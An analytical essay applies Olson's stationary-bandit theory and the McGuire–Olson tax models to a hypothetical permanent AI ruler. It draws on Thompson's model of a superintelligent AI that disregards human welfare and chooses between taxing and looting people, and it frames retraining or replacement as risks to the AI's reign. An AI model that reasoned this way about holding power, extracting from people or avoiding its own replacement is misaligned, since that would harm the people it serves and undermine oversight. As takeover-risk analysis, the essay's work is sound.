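# Would a permanent AI ruler restrain itself? Olson's stationary bandit and the encompassing interest

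## Why a settled bandit takes less than a passing one

The economist Mancur Olson (1932–1998), of the University of Maryland, used the idea of a stationary bandit to explain why a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects may still keep order among them, leave them part of what they earn and pay for levees and police. A *roving bandit* robs a population and moves on, with no stake in what it produces afterwards. A *stationary bandit* holds a territory, monopolizes theft there and steals through regular taxes. Olson argued that self-interest alone leads a stationary bandit to take a smaller share than a roving one, because he lives off what his victims produce later.

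The same self-interest might also hold back a machine. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagined an AI system far stronger than people, with no concern for their welfare and no rival to which they could flee, and concluded that it would take only some of what people make if it were patient enough. A *permanent AI ruler* is a slightly broader idea. It is an AI system that has final authority over a territory and that no human institution can remove, whether or not it surpasses people at everything. No AI system holds such authority now. Olson wrote about kings, warlords and dictators, and his argument rests on conditions that he could often take for granted in their case. Whether it applies to a permanent AI ruler depends on which of those conditions would still hold.

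### Why large societies do not agree on order

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) begins with a remark Olson had read as a student in Edward Banfield's 1958 account of a poor village in southern Italy. One villager preferred monarchy to any other system. A king owns his country, he reasoned, and so looks after it as people look after a house that belongs to them: "when the wiring is wrong, he fixes it". This jarred with Olson's democratic convictions, but he could not deny that someone who owned a country would have a reason to make it productive. He wanted a proper theory of dictatorship that would show how much of the villager's argument was right.

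Many of the things a country needs someone to provide are what economists call *public goods*, which serve everyone in a territory at once, such as flood levees, quarantines, and streets free of violence. Peace matters most because little else gets produced without it. People who expect to be robbed have little reason to produce anything worth stealing, so a lawless society loses more than the goods that are stolen. Nearly everyone in it would gain from order, but it doesn't follow that they will agree to create it, though theories of the social contract suppose they will.

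Olson thought that whether people establish order by agreement depends on how many of them there are. Hunter-gatherer bands usually number 50 or 100 people, or a handful of families. Each family's share of the benefit of peace is large enough to outweigh its own sacrifices, and it can make its cooperation conditional on that of its neighbours. Bands of this size do normally keep order by consent, many of them without a chief. Nobody gains much by conquering them, either, because captives at that level of technology produce too little above subsistence to be worth guarding. In a society of a million, the typical person who helps to establish order bears the full burden of helping but receives only about a millionth of the benefit. Each person therefore does better to leave the work to others, and it does not get done. Olson added that no one had ever found a large society that obtained order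 through an agreement among its members.

The same arithmetic explains why thieves do not hold back for the sake of the economy they steal from. Theft makes a society poorer, which leaves thieves as a class with less to steal. But as Olson (2000) pointed out in *Power and Prosperity*, a single thief among a million people bears about one-millionth of the damage his theft does to output, while he alone gives up whatever he leaves behind, so he takes all he can.

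A Mafia family that controls all the crime in a neighbourhood loses a good part of its income if robbery drives out the shops. It earns more by selling the shops protection, against other criminals and against itself, at a price they can afford. According to Olson, an outbreak of ordinary theft there is usually a sign that the family is losing control.

### The warlord and the White Wolf

Olson came upon this idea by chance while reading James Sheridan's 1966 study of Feng Yu-hsiang (now spelled Feng Yuxiang), one of the warlords who divided much of China among themselves in the 1920s. Warlords led armed bands, conquered territory, declared themselves its lords, taxed the inhabitants heavily and kept much of the proceeds. Feng suppressed bandits with unusual energy, and Olson credited him with defeating the sizeable army of a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Olson wrote that most people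 in Feng's domain apparently much preferred him to the bandits. This seemed odd, because a warlord had no better claim to their property than White Wolf did and took it continuously, whereas the bandits soon left.

Farmers who expect roving bandits have little reason to grow or store more than they can hide, so the bandits soon find little to steal. If one bandit leader is strong enough to seize the district and keep the others out, he can tax whatever his victims produce next year. He then has a reason to take less, because a rate close to 100 percent would leave them no reason to produce it.

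In Olson's example, a ruler who takes 95 percent of output leaves people 5 percent. If he cuts the rate to 90 percent, they keep 10 percent, which doubles their reward for the same work. Olson thought that output and tax receipts might well rise by a large multiple as a result, but the ruler collects more than before once output grows by a little under 6 percent.

A bandit who means to stay has reasons to enlarge his *tax base*, the income or output from which he can take a share, as well as to spare it. He forbids murder and maiming because dead or crippled subjects pay less tax. He punishes theft by anyone else so that people can count on keeping what his taxes leave them and can save and invest. He also pays for public goods with money he could have spent on himself, wherever they raise taxable income by enough to repay him. Olson attributes this behavior to an *encompassing interest*,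 a stake in a society's total income large enough that the holder gains from raising that income. The lone thief has no such interest. The Mafia family has a moderate one, and the stationary bandit has a stronger one because no government's tax collector competes with him.

Olson called the result "the first blessing of the invisible hand", borrowing Adam Smith's image of people who serve the public unintentionally by pursuing their own interests. He also concluded from it that governments of large populations normally began with whoever could organize the most violence, and that these winners claimed to rule by divine right or popular consent.

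The example is historically shaky, and *The Demand and Supply of Protection* (Yu, Chen and Lai, 2017) calls it "ahistorical". The campaign against White Wolf was in 1914, several years before Feng became a warlord, and by Feng's own account his troops fired 200,000 rounds in one battle and inflicted only 200 casualties. Feng also never held one place long enough to tax it much, so he is a poor example of a stationary bandit.

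White Wolf, whose name was Bai Lang, fits the role of roving bandit only a little better. He did rove. The China Project's *White Wolf* (2022) describes a force that grew from a few dozen men early in 1912 to more than 20,000, ranged across five provinces and fell apart before his death in August 1914. His men carried out a massacre at Taozhou, in Gansu. But a folk song praised him for robbing the rich to help the poor, and stories spread that he handed out stolen grain during famine. At least some villagers seem to have seen him as more than a plunderer, which is all Olson's scheme allows a roving bandit to be.

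The evidence from other warlords is mixed. The Association for Asian Studies' *A Tale of Two Warlords* confirms that Feng's soldiers were unusually disciplined, paid for what they requisitioned and rarely abused civilians. It also describes how Zhang Zongchang ruined Shandong province, which he governed from 1925 to 1928. By 1927 the provincial school system had collapsed, and Zhang's government had printed so much money that it was nearly worthless. Peasants formed a militia, the Red Spears, to fight his troops. Olson's theory can explain this if Zhang expected to lose the province soon, because he would then have had little reason to spare it. But that explanation can be made to fit almost any warlord unless there is separate evidence of how long he expected to last. A broader comparison favours Olson. Diao, in *Do “stationary Bandits” Promote Economic Growth?*, found that firms in Chinese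 counties with a warlord garrison grew faster between 1916 and 1927 than firms in counties without one.

Olson deduces his conclusion from what a self-interested ruler stands to gain, so it does not depend on Feng's career. The warlords are best read as illustrations of the reasoning, and some of them fit it awkwardly.

### The same self-interest takes the most it can

Olson called the village monarchist's comparison "profoundly misleading", although the argument so far seems to support it. The owner of one house can charge only the market rent. An autocrat in effect owns all the wealth of a country, including its people's capacity to work, so he can charge a monopoly price on everything. He has an owner's reason to fix the wiring, but he has just as good a reason to raise the rent as high as is profitable.

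Summaries of Olson's argument tend to leave out that the self-interest that leads a bandit to settle and govern also leads him to "extract the maximum possible surplus from the whole society". *Extraction* means whatever a ruler takes from its subjects for its own ends, such as a tax that pays for a palace, and excludes what it spends on them, such as a tax that pays for a levee. Olson's autocrat keeps raising taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy so much that he would be worse off. McGuire and Olson (1996) later worked this out formally in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. The autocrat's subjects are better off than they would be under anarchy, but they pay the tax rate that benefits him most. Olson thought that the Bourbon kings of France, the Habsburg kings of Spain and the later Roman Empire had all taxed at about that level or beyond it.

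An AI ruler would have no body to feed and clothe, but this would not by itself mean that it took little from its subjects, because personal consumption has rarely been an autocrat's largest expense. Olson observed that Versailles and the Taj Mahal were expensive, but that most of the social cost of autocracy came from the pursuit of military power, international prestige and more territory. Soviet dictators used a large share of everything their country produced to satisfy their preferences.

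Olson rejected the common phrase "predatory state" because a predator does nothing for its prey. He wrote that the stationary bandit is "more like the rancher", who gives his cattle protection and water, than the "wolf that preys on the elk". He meant the comparison to favour the autocrat, and compared with anarchy, it does. But it is less reassuring for the autocrat's subjects, since a rancher looks after his cattle because he intends to sell them.

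Olson compared the settled ruler with roving bandits, and nearly any order is better than being raided by them. People who already live under a working government would be giving up something much better than anarchy. For them, a ruler's reasons to keep the peace and mend the levees are only weak evidence that its rule would be tolerable.

### An argument about incentives

Olson's bandit is exactly as selfish after he settles as he was on the road. All that changes is how much of the future harvest he can expect to collect. The argument therefore doesn't rely on the older and more familiar worry about rulers' character, such as Montesquieu's view that experience shows "every man invested with power is apt to abuse it". Olson assumed the same selfish motive for leaders in democracies and dictatorships, and acknowledged that this was a caricature, adopted partly to keep the comparison fair.

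That makes the argument easier to apply to a machine than most writing about tyranny, because it doesn't require showing that power would corrupt an AI system, or that an AI system has a character to corrupt. Thompson also explains the system's conduct towards people by the incentives it faces, and explicitly assumes that it gives human welfare no weight.

The argument also doesn't depend on the threat of revolt. A million subjects who would each gain from overthrowing a tyrant face the same problem as a million people who would each gain from order, because whoever acts bears the risk and everyone shares the benefit. Olson therefore expected resolute autocrats to survive even when they inflicted terrible suffering, and he thought those who fell did so for other reasons, such as a disputed succession. Any restraint his theory predicts has to come from what the ruler itself stands to gain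 or lose. This makes the theory worth testing on a ruler that elections, courts and uprisings could not restrain or remove.

Olson's theory assumes that the bandit wants revenue. The economist Tyler Cowen questioned this assumption in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006). Stalin and Mao were firmly settled rulers, but they may have been maximizing personal power or something more idiosyncratic. Cowen added that a settled ruler has a lot to lose, and so may resist making his people freer and richer for fear that they will overthrow him. A permanent AI ruler would by definition have less reason to fear this, but the doubt about motive still fully applies. Olson allowed that history depends on the "morals and temperaments" of the powerful as well as on their incentives.

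A ruler will restrain itself for Olson's reasons only if it gives real weight to future income and depends on what its subjects produce. Taking more from them must also weaken their incentive to produce, and their prosperity must serve the ruler's aims.

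## How much a self-interested ruler taxes and spends

A ruler who takes less than everything might still take 90 percent. Olson and the economist Martin McGuire studied how much a purely selfish ruler would take. Their ruler decides how heavily to tax and how much to spend on public goods, and he chooses the combination that leaves him with the most for himself. They then asked the same questions about a majority that governs a democracy, to compare the two.

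### The ruler's two decisions

*The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, by Azfar and McGuire, gives a compact version of the model in which output, Y, depends on the tax rate, T, and on the amount of public goods, G, that the ruler pays for. A higher tax rate lowers output, and more public goods raise it. *Deadweight loss* is the output that people don't produce because of a tax, so neither the taxpayer nor the ruler gets it.

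The ruler collects TY in taxes, spends G and keeps the rest. He therefore chooses T and G to make this as large as possible:

TY − G

His subjects' welfare appears nowhere in the expression.

When he raises the tax rate a little, he collects more on everything people still produce, but they produce less, and he loses his share of the output that disappears. Let Y_T stand for the change in output per unit of extra tax, which is a negative number. A higher rate pays as long as Y + T·Y_T is above zero. He stops where it reaches zero, which is where

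Y_T = −Y/T

A self-interested ruler raises the tax rate to the *revenue-maximizing rate*, where a further increase would lose him as much revenue by shrinking output as it would bring in. At that point, raising the rate by 1 percent of its current level shrinks output by 1 percent. The revenue-maximizing rate depends on how strongly people respond to taxes, and he could usually set a higher rate if the tax were harder to evade.

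The decision about public goods works in a similar way. One more unit costs the ruler 1 and raises output by an amount written Y_G, of which he collects the share T. He keeps spending as long as T·Y_G is more than 1, and stops where

Y_G = 1/T

Under the *reciprocal rule*, a ruler who receives a share S of any extra national income spends on public goods until the last dollar spent adds 1/S dollars to that income. For an autocrat who lives entirely off taxes, S is the tax rate. In Olson's example, a ruler collects one-third of any increase in national income, so he stops spending when his last dollar adds three dollars to it. Suppose a levee would add two dollars to national income for every dollar it cost. The country would gain from it, but this ruler would get back only 67 cents for each dollar he spent, so he would not build it.

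The rule also means that a ruler who collects a very small share of income will fund few projects. If he could collect only 5 percent, he would pay only for projects that raised total income by at least twenty dollars for each dollar spent. Olson could therefore say that the tax rate determines how encompassing an autocrat's interest is.

### The same economy under three conditions

An invented economy shows what these two rules leave for the people who live under them. Suppose that

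Y = 20 · √G · (1 − T)

The square root means that each extra unit of public goods raises output less than the one before. The last factor means that output falls steadily as the tax rate rises and reaches zero at 100 percent. The numbers are only illustrative, but McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, used the same formula with 64 in place of 20 and got the same tax rates.

If nobody provides any public goods, G is zero and so is output. This is the model's version of anarchy.

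An autocrat who takes over collects 20·√G·T(1 − T) in taxes. T(1 − T) is largest when T is 1/2, so his best tax rate is 50 percent however much he spends on public goods. His surplus is then 5√G − G, which is largest when G is 6.25. Output is then 25. The ruler collects 12.5, spends 6.25 on public goods and keeps 6.25, and his subjects keep the other 12.5.

Both conditions above hold here. If he raised the rate to 51 percent, output would fall to 24.5 and his receipts would drop from 12.5 to 12.495. His last unit of public goods raises output by 2, which is the reciprocal of one-half.

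A government by consensus would tax only to pay for public goods, so it would spend everything it collects (TY = G). It would choose the tax rate that maximizes what people keep, (1 − T)Y. Substituting TY = G into the formula for output gives √G = 20·T(1 − T), so people keep 400·T(1 − T)³, which is largest when T is 1/4. At that rate, public goods come to about 14.1, output is 56.25, and people keep about 42.2.

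Subjects keep 12.5 under the autocrat, which is far better than the nothing they would have under anarchy, but they would keep more than three times as much under consensus. By ruling for himself, the autocrat gains 6.25, while his subjects lose almost 30. Most of what they lose never reaches him because it is output that nobody produces.

The reciprocal rule alone does not explain the gap, because in this example the consensus government also stops when the last unit of public goods raises output by 2. It has no surplus, so it would have to raise taxes to pay for another unit, and the deadweight loss would use up the benefit. But it provides more public goods than the autocrat before reaching that point, because people make better use of roads and courts when they are taxed less. The lower tax rate alone would make output 50 percent higher than under the autocrat, and the additional public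 goods then raise that higher output by another 50 percent.

The comparison with anarchy is less secure than the comparison with consensus because only the first depends on the formula's assumption that output is zero without public goods. People without a government do produce something, and if they could keep more than 12.5 in this economy, they would be better off without the autocrat. The two conditions do not rule that out.

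### Why a ruling majority takes less

Consensus government is an ideal. Olson assumes that democratic leaders are as selfish as his autocrat and will do whatever it takes to win. A candidate needs only a majority, and might win one by taxing everybody and giving the revenue to just over half of the voters. Olson asks whether such a majority would set taxes as high as an autocrat would.

He concluded that it would not, because the people in the majority also work for a living. Suppose the revenue-maximizing rate is one-third and the majority earns one-third of the national income. At that rate, the last dollar an autocrat collects reduces national income by three dollars. He would have collected a third of that in taxes, so he gains one dollar, loses one and breaks even. A majority that set the same rate would also gain one dollar and lose one in taxes, but it would lose another dollar in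 earnings, so it does better with a lower rate.

McGuire's 2001 paper expresses this with one more quantity, F, the fraction of market income that the ruling group earns. The group's share of any extra income is

S = F + (1 − F)T

A ruling group that earns market income keeps its own fraction, F, of any extra income, since it pays the tax on that part to itself. It also collects tax on what everyone else earns. Together these make up its share, S. An autocrat has no market income, so his F is zero and his S equals the tax rate, T. The larger a group's F, the lower the tax rate it prefers. In the invented economy, the group's best rate is (1 − 2F)/(2 − 2F), as long as that rate raises enough to pay for the public goods it wants. A group that earns one-fifth of the income would set a tax of 37.5 percent, while an autocrat would set 50 percent.

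As F rises, the ruling group wants lower taxes and more public goods, until eventually no money is left over for itself. A group whose stake reaches this threshold has a *super-encompassing interest*. It redistributes nothing to itself and governs as a consensus of everyone would, even though it is still self-interested and includes only part of the population. McGuire's proof that the threshold is always below 100 percent assumes that taxes distort incentives and that nobody can produce anything without public goods.

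In the invented economy, a ruling group stops paying itself out of taxes once it earns a third of all income. It then receives a third of the benefit of public goods and pays a third of the taxes that fund them, so the policy that suits it best also suits everyone. A group with a larger share would not gain from lower taxes, because it would lose public goods worth more to it than the tax it saved.

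| Outcome in the invented economy | No public goods | Autocrat | Ruling group that earns one-fifth of income | Consensus, or a ruling group that earns one-third or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rate | none | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Public goods | 0 | 6.25 | 9.8 | 14.1 |
| Output | 0 | 25 | 39.1 | 56.25 |
| Surplus the rulers pay themselves | 0 | 6.25 | 4.9 | 0 |
| What all earners keep after tax | 0 | 12.5 | 24.4 | 42.2 |

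### Where an AI ruler would stand

An AI ruler that earned no income in the economy it taxed would be in the same position as Olson's autocrat. Lower output would hurt it only by reducing its tax receipts. Unless it cared about its subjects' income apart from the tax it yields, it would have no reason to set a rate below the one that maximizes revenue.

Owning businesses in the territory would restrain an AI ruler only if the tax it imposed on others also reduced its own earnings. In the model, the tax does reduce them, so a large enough holding would make the ruler super-encompassing. But if the ruler could exempt its businesses, or if it ran them with machines whose output didn't depend on the tax rate, the income from them would give it much less reason to hold down taxes on everyone else.

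McGuire examined a human version of this problem, in which a government perfectly represents one population, the "home" sector, and also controls a separate population inside the same borders, which he called a colony. He had ethnic minorities in mind. The government can set different tax rates for the two and can build roads or courts in one without building them in the other. Although it represents the home population perfectly, it taxes the colony at exactly the rate an autocrat would choose and invests there only as much as an autocrat would. If the colony yields enough revenue, the home population pays no tax at all and divides the surplus.

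A permanent AI ruler might likewise faithfully serve some group, such as its owners or a population of other AI systems. People whose earnings were separate from that group's would still face the autocrat's tax rate. In McGuire's model, they are better off when the ruler must pay the same taxes and use the same public goods as they do.

Letting people keep elected local governments might not help either, at least financially. Some policy makers had proposed giving minority regions control of their own taxes and spending to protect them from a predatory centre. Azfar and McGuire showed that if the centre already taxes as an autocrat would, a perfectly democratic local government does best by doing nothing.

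Suppose that, in the invented economy, a council in the autocrat's territory adds a local tax of 4 percentage points to pay for one more unit of public goods. Its citizens pay about 1 in tax. The higher rate also reduces output by about 2, of which they would have kept half, so they lose about 1 more. The public goods raise output by 2, and they keep about 1 of that. They end up about 1 worse off, because the ruler already taxes them so heavily that even useful projects are not worth a further tax. This result covers only taxing and spending, and it assumes that local public goods do the same job as the ruler's, so a council might still be valuable for other reasons.

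### Dourado's objection

In *An Olsonian puzzle*, the economist Eli Dourado found that more democratic countries tend to have larger governments, the opposite of what we would expect if majorities tax less than autocrats. He compared government spending in 162 countries, as recorded by the Heritage Foundation, with the Economist Intelligence Unit's index of democracy. His estimates imply that, at average wealth, a complete autocracy would spend about 24.5 percent of national income and a complete democracy about 37.5 percent. The relationship also held when he used tax burdens instead of spending and when he allowed for differences in income per person.

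Dourado's figures are a serious problem for the model as a description of actual governments, because they reverse the difference it predicts. In the invented economy, the autocrat collects half of output and the consensus government collects a quarter.

Part of the trouble may be that official figures miss the surplus an autocrat keeps. In the invented economy, public goods take up 25 percent of output under both governments, and the whole difference in taxation is this surplus. The shares are exactly equal because of the form of the equation. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, pointed out that Cobb-Douglas production functions, which economists use very widely, can give public investment the same share of income under selfish and benevolent governments. He also found that an autocrat may provide more public capital than a benevolent government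 once people can choose how much to work, because heavy taxation depletes the tax base and the autocrat invests to make up some of the loss. A model of this kind therefore gives little reason to expect an autocracy to spend a smaller share of income on public goods. It does imply that the autocrat takes a surplus on top, which official figures are more likely to miss than the spending on public goods.

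Rulers have many ways to take money without recording it as a tax. In Tanzania, according to the CORE Econ textbook that includes *Modelling a self-interested political elite*, agricultural marketing boards bought crops from farmers at low prices and sold them abroad for much more. Bribes have a similar effect. In one of McGuire's examples from 2001, corrupt tax collectors pocket as much as they hand over to the autocrat's treasury. The autocrat then does best with an official tax rate of 25 percent, although his subjects pay 50. An honest consensus government in the same economy also sets a rate of 25 percent, so a comparison of official receipts would make the two governments look equally demanding.

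Unrecorded extraction could explain why autocratic governments look smaller than they are, but not why democratic ones are so large. Olson warned that it would be "wrong to conclude that democracies will necessarily redistribute less than dictatorships", since many of them are not run by an encompassing majority. Small parties and lobbies often decide what the government does on the issues that concern them. A typical American lobby, he wrote, represents less than 1 percent of the country's earning capacity. By the reciprocal rule, it has no reason to stop seeking favours until each dollar it wins costs society at least a hundred.

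That may well be true, but it makes the theory much harder to test. If we take low taxes in a democracy as a sign that an encompassing majority is in charge, and high taxes as a sign that lobbies are, then the size of government cannot count against the theory. A better test would be how governments spend the money. McGuire and Olson's reasoning implies that a ruler with a larger stake in market earnings should spend more of its revenue on things that make the whole economy productive.

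Kammas and Sarantides (2019), in *Do dictatorships redistribute more?*, ran such a test on data from 1960 to 2010. They found no relationship between regime type and the level of taxation, which is not what Olson predicted but is weaker evidence against him than Dourado's result. Democracies spent more on health and education, and dictatorships relied more on cash transfers. This difference in spending fits the model reasonably well. In Kammas and Sarantides's version, which adds saving and growth over time, a ruler with a larger stake in private income sets a lower tax rate and spends a larger share of the revenue on public services.

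Earlier studies of taxation had mixed results. Kammas and Sarantides cite some that found no clear effect of democracy and one that found it raised revenue. The evidence on transfers is also mixed. Espuelas (2012), in *Are dictatorships less redistributive?*, examined Spain and Portugal between 1950 and 1980 and found that their dictatorships provided less social protection and funded it in a less redistributive way.

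Even where dictatorships do pay more in transfers, the transfers don't fit the model well, because Olson's autocrat redistributes to himself. Kammas and Sarantides measured redistribution by how much taxes and transfers reduced income inequality, so at least some of the money must have reached people with lower incomes. They explain the transfers as cash that dictators give to groups whose political support they need. McGuire and Olson's autocrat doesn't need anyone's support, because the model leaves out the possibility that he might lose power.

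In the CORE Econ textbook's model of a dictator, taxes do not reduce output, so only his fear of removal limits them. He has a 10 percent chance of losing office each year even if he collects only the $5 million that public services cost. The more he collects beyond that, the sooner he can expect an uprising or a coup. He does best by taking $57.5 million a year, although this shortens his expected time in office from ten years to five. If he took $89 million, he could expect only two.

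Most of the autocrats in Dourado's data presumably had both reasons for restraint, since taxing too heavily would reduce output and they could lose power. His estimate of 24.5 percent for a complete autocracy may therefore be well below what a ruler would take if nobody could remove it. A permanent AI ruler would not need to buy support or keep taxes down to avoid a coup, so its only reason for restraint would be the one McGuire and Olson described, the loss of output.

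## Whether permanence makes a ruler patient and its promises believable

The prospect of lost output restrains a ruler only if the ruler expects to still be in power when the loss arrives. A ruler who seizes a farmer's cattle gets the meat at once but gives up taxes on the herd that would have come in over many years.

Olson argued that a ruler gains by confiscating any asset whose tax yield over his expected time in power is less than its value. Suppose a herd would fetch 100 if the ruler seized and sold it, but brings in 10 a year in taxes if he leaves it alone. Setting interest aside, he takes the herd if he expects to last five years but not if he expects to last twenty. An autocrat who cares only about getting through the next year will also repudiate his debts, stop enforcing long-term contracts and print money. If he has no reason to consider the future, he has the same incentives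 as a roving bandit, however long he has already ruled.

Olson thought this gave a king's subjects a selfish reason to sincerely wish him a long life. It also helped explain why people used to favour dynasties, even though a king's son is almost never the most talented person for the job. A king who expects his children to rule after him, and cares about it, will plan further ahead. An obvious heir also makes a fight over the succession less likely. An absolute ruler cannot let an independent body choose his successor, because a body strong enough to do that could also remove him. This makes autocracies prone to succession fights.

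These problems arise largely because kings die. Olson observed that fast growth under a capable dictator lasts for only one or two reigns, and that there has never been a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected property. A ruler that never died might seem to be the best kind of autocrat, because it would need no heir and could wait as long as it liked for its taxes.

### Thompson's four cases

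Thompson makes a version of this argument for an AI system whose goal is to make paperclips and which needs zinc that belongs to people. Thompson considers four situations in which people have different means of protecting themselves.

In the first case, a government can still punish the system, for example by cutting off its electricity or computing power. The system would most like to steal the zinc and go unpunished. Its second choice is to buy the zinc, and the worst outcome is to steal it and be punished. People will punish a theft only if doing so harms them less than tolerating it. The system therefore buys the zinc when it expects to be punished but, much like a shoplifter, steals it when the theft is too small for people to punish or punishing it would do them too much harm.

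In the second, the system is too strong for any government to punish, but equally strong systems rule the neighbouring territories, and people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The system can either steal everything or skim, taking little enough that people stay. If it ever steals, people move that production away permanently and its yearly takings fall, so a patient system skims.

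The third case is closest to a permanent AI ruler. The system has no rivals, or the rivals collude, and people cannot leave. It can loot everything, which brings in S in the first year but only s in each later year, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce. Or it can collect a moderate tax, T, every year. It could also pay for the zinc, but it never does, because that always leaves it with less than taxing.

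The choice depends on the system's *discount factor*, δ, which is what a gain one year from now is worth today, as a fraction of the same gain received now. A tax of T every year for ever is worth T/(1 − δ). Looting is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The system taxes rather than loots if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose looting would bring in 100 in the first year and 5 in each later year, while taxing would bring in 30 every year. Compared with taxing, looting gains the system 70 in the first year and loses it 25 in every later year. The system taxes if its discount factor is at least 70/95, or about 0.737. At a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and looting 145; at 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and looting 105.

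Thompson calls the conditions for restraint surprisingly weak, but they are stricter when a country's accumulated wealth is large compared with the tax it pays each year, because looting is then more tempting. If the yearly tax were 10 instead of 30, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.947.

The model is also simpler than McGuire and Olson's in ways that affect how much people gain from a ruler's patience. The system does not choose the tax rate, and it spends nothing on levees or police. Thompson assumes the system would still want what people make, because of comparative advantage. A patient ruler in this model leaves people enough to keep them working and does nothing else for them.

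In the fourth case, the system gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AI systems have weak claims to the same zinc. It therefore has no reason to tax and will steal any surplus it finds, so people produce only enough for themselves. The system can then leave them alone or pay them in advance for zinc they will make later. It will pay in advance if the trade, discounted for the delay, is worth at least as much as leaving them alone. If the trade is worth 50 and leaving them alone is worth 40, the system's discount factor for the delay must be at least 0.8. Thompson adapted this case from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule.

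The payoffs in the model suggest that the fourth case is not the worst for people if the system is patient, although Thompson presents it as the worst. People who are paid in advance do as well as they would from ordinary trade, which is their best outcome in the model, while the monopolist's subjects pay tax and get nothing for it.

Under a ruler that only taxes, each subject does better by producing a surplus and paying the tax than by refusing to produce one. In the fourth case, a person loses nothing by refusing, because the system would steal whatever extra he made. A general refusal by taxed subjects would require cooperation among millions of people, which Olson thought large societies could not achieve by agreement.

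### Training for short-sightedness

Joe Carlsmith, Elliott Thornley and others have suggested that AI systems with short-term preferences would be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson uses the third case to argue that training systems to be short-sighted could backfire, because a powerful system that cared only about the near future would loot people instead of taxing them, as a patient system would.

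The two views are compatible. A system that cares only about the next hour has little reason to spend years taking over a country. If it came to rule anyway, perhaps because people gradually handed decisions over to it, its short-sightedness would make it a worse ruler. Whether such training is a good idea therefore depends on how much it reduces the chance that a system takes power and how much worse it makes the system's rule if it gains power anyway. Thompson's model is relevant only to the second question, because it starts with the system already in power.

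### An ageless ruler can still be impatient

Thompson expects a digital system to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself. Nearly all of its existence lies in the future, so it should give the future much more weight than a human would. But a long life does not by itself make anyone patient, and Thompson's own warning about short-sighted training assumes that a system could last indefinitely and still care mostly about the present.

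Even a ruler that cares equally about every year has reasons to prefer wealth now. It may lose power before it collects next year's tax, and it may be able to put today's loot to profitable use. Let h be the chance each year that something ends its rule or changes its aims, and let r be the yearly return it could earn on what it takes. Its discount factor is then

δ = (1 − h)/(1 + r)

The formula assumes that what the ruler has already taken still counts as a gain if the ruler later loses power. This would be true of a system that wanted paperclips and had already made them. Any built-in preference for the present would lower the discount factor further.

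With a 5 percent yearly risk and a 30 percent return, the discount factor is 0.95/1.3, or 0.731, just below the 0.737 needed for taxing to match looting in the example. Looting is worth 113.6 and taxing 111.4, so the ageless ruler loots. At this discount factor, the first ten years account for about 96 percent of the value of an endless stream of taxes, so the centuries after that hardly affect the decision.

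| Yearly risk of losing power or changing aims | No return on loot | 10% return | 30% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00, taxes | 0.91, taxes | 0.77, taxes |
| 5% | 0.95, taxes | 0.86, taxes | 0.73, loots |
| 20% | 0.80, taxes | 0.73, loots | 0.62, loots |

A permanent AI ruler could still lose power to something other than a human institution. A rival AI system could defeat it, or a newer version with different aims could replace it. Retraining might remove the goal it was saving for, even if the machine kept running. In Olson's terms, a system that expects a successor with different aims is like a king without an heir. If its yearly risk of losing power in one of these ways were 5 percent, its expected reign would be about twenty years, shorter than the reigns of many human kings.

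In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, the economist Roger Myerson (2008) modelled a ruler whose rivals arrive at random. One example shows how much such risks can matter. The ruler collects 90 a year, discounts the future at 5 percent and can expect a challenger every five years on average. An endless income of 90 a year would be worth 1,800 to him, but the income he can count on before the next challenger arrives is worth only 360.

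A return of 30 percent is far above what ordinary investments pay, but it is less far-fetched for a ruler that could use seized metal and electricity to build machines that build more machines. The same technology might also make people more productive, however. If tax receipts and the wealth available to loot both grew by 5 percent a year, the effective discount factor in the example would rise from 0.731 to 0.767, and the ruler would tax rather than loot. The ruler's choice therefore depends on how far the return on loot exceeds the growth of what people produce.

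The ruler also has to keep finding restraint worthwhile. It might tax moderately for two hundred years and then discover a much better use for everything its subjects own. An ageless ruler would have more chances than any king to reach a point where looting served it better than restraint.

### Clark's whales

The mathematician Colin Clark found a similar problem for an owner with no rivals and a secure hold on the resource. In 1973, economists mostly blamed overfishing on competition, because any fish one boat left behind would go to another. Clark argued that even a sole owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation" (quoted in the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish*, 2007).

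His best-known example was the blue whale. Onofri and Nunes (2015), in *Microeconomic framework for the economics of whales*, put its maximum rate of reproduction at perhaps 4 to 5 percent a year, which is less than other investments can pay. Suppose a company owns whales worth $100 million. If it keeps the population steady, it can catch at most $5 million worth a year. If it kills them all and invests the money at 10 percent, it earns $10 million a year, so even a company that lasts forever could prefer to kill them.

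Clark's owner has an encompassing interest in the whales, since it bears the whole loss if they disappear. That interest does not protect them, because the owner can earn more by catching them all and investing the money elsewhere. A ruler that earns more from machines than from its subjects' growing output would be in much the same position.

Clark's result depends on further conditions, as Sinn (1982) noted. An important one is that even the last animals must be worth more than they cost to catch. The University of Washington's article describes a reply by Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn, who studied four fisheries for tuna, prawns and orange roughy. They found that fishing becomes unprofitable long before a stock runs out, because scarce fish are expensive to catch. *Saving the Whales*, by Allen and Keay, found that policies aimed purely at profit could have saved the eastern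 Arctic bowhead whale and also raised the whalers' incomes.

Human rulers often faced the same rising cost. Soldiers can easily empty a granary, but searching every farmhouse for buried coins may cost more than the coins are worth. Hiding wealth would protect people less from a ruler that could trace everything they owned.

The size of the initial stock also matters. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, showed that a large stock can be safe even when the owner discounts the future faster than the species can grow. But even a patient owner may finish off a small stock, because a population barely above the minimum it needs to survive takes so long to rebuild. By analogy, an AI ruler that took over a rich, working economy would have more reason to preserve it than one that had wrecked the economy while seizing power.

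### Why nobody can hold an absolute ruler to its word

Even a patient ruler needs its subjects to believe that it is patient, because they pay for a workshop or an orchard long before they earn the money back.

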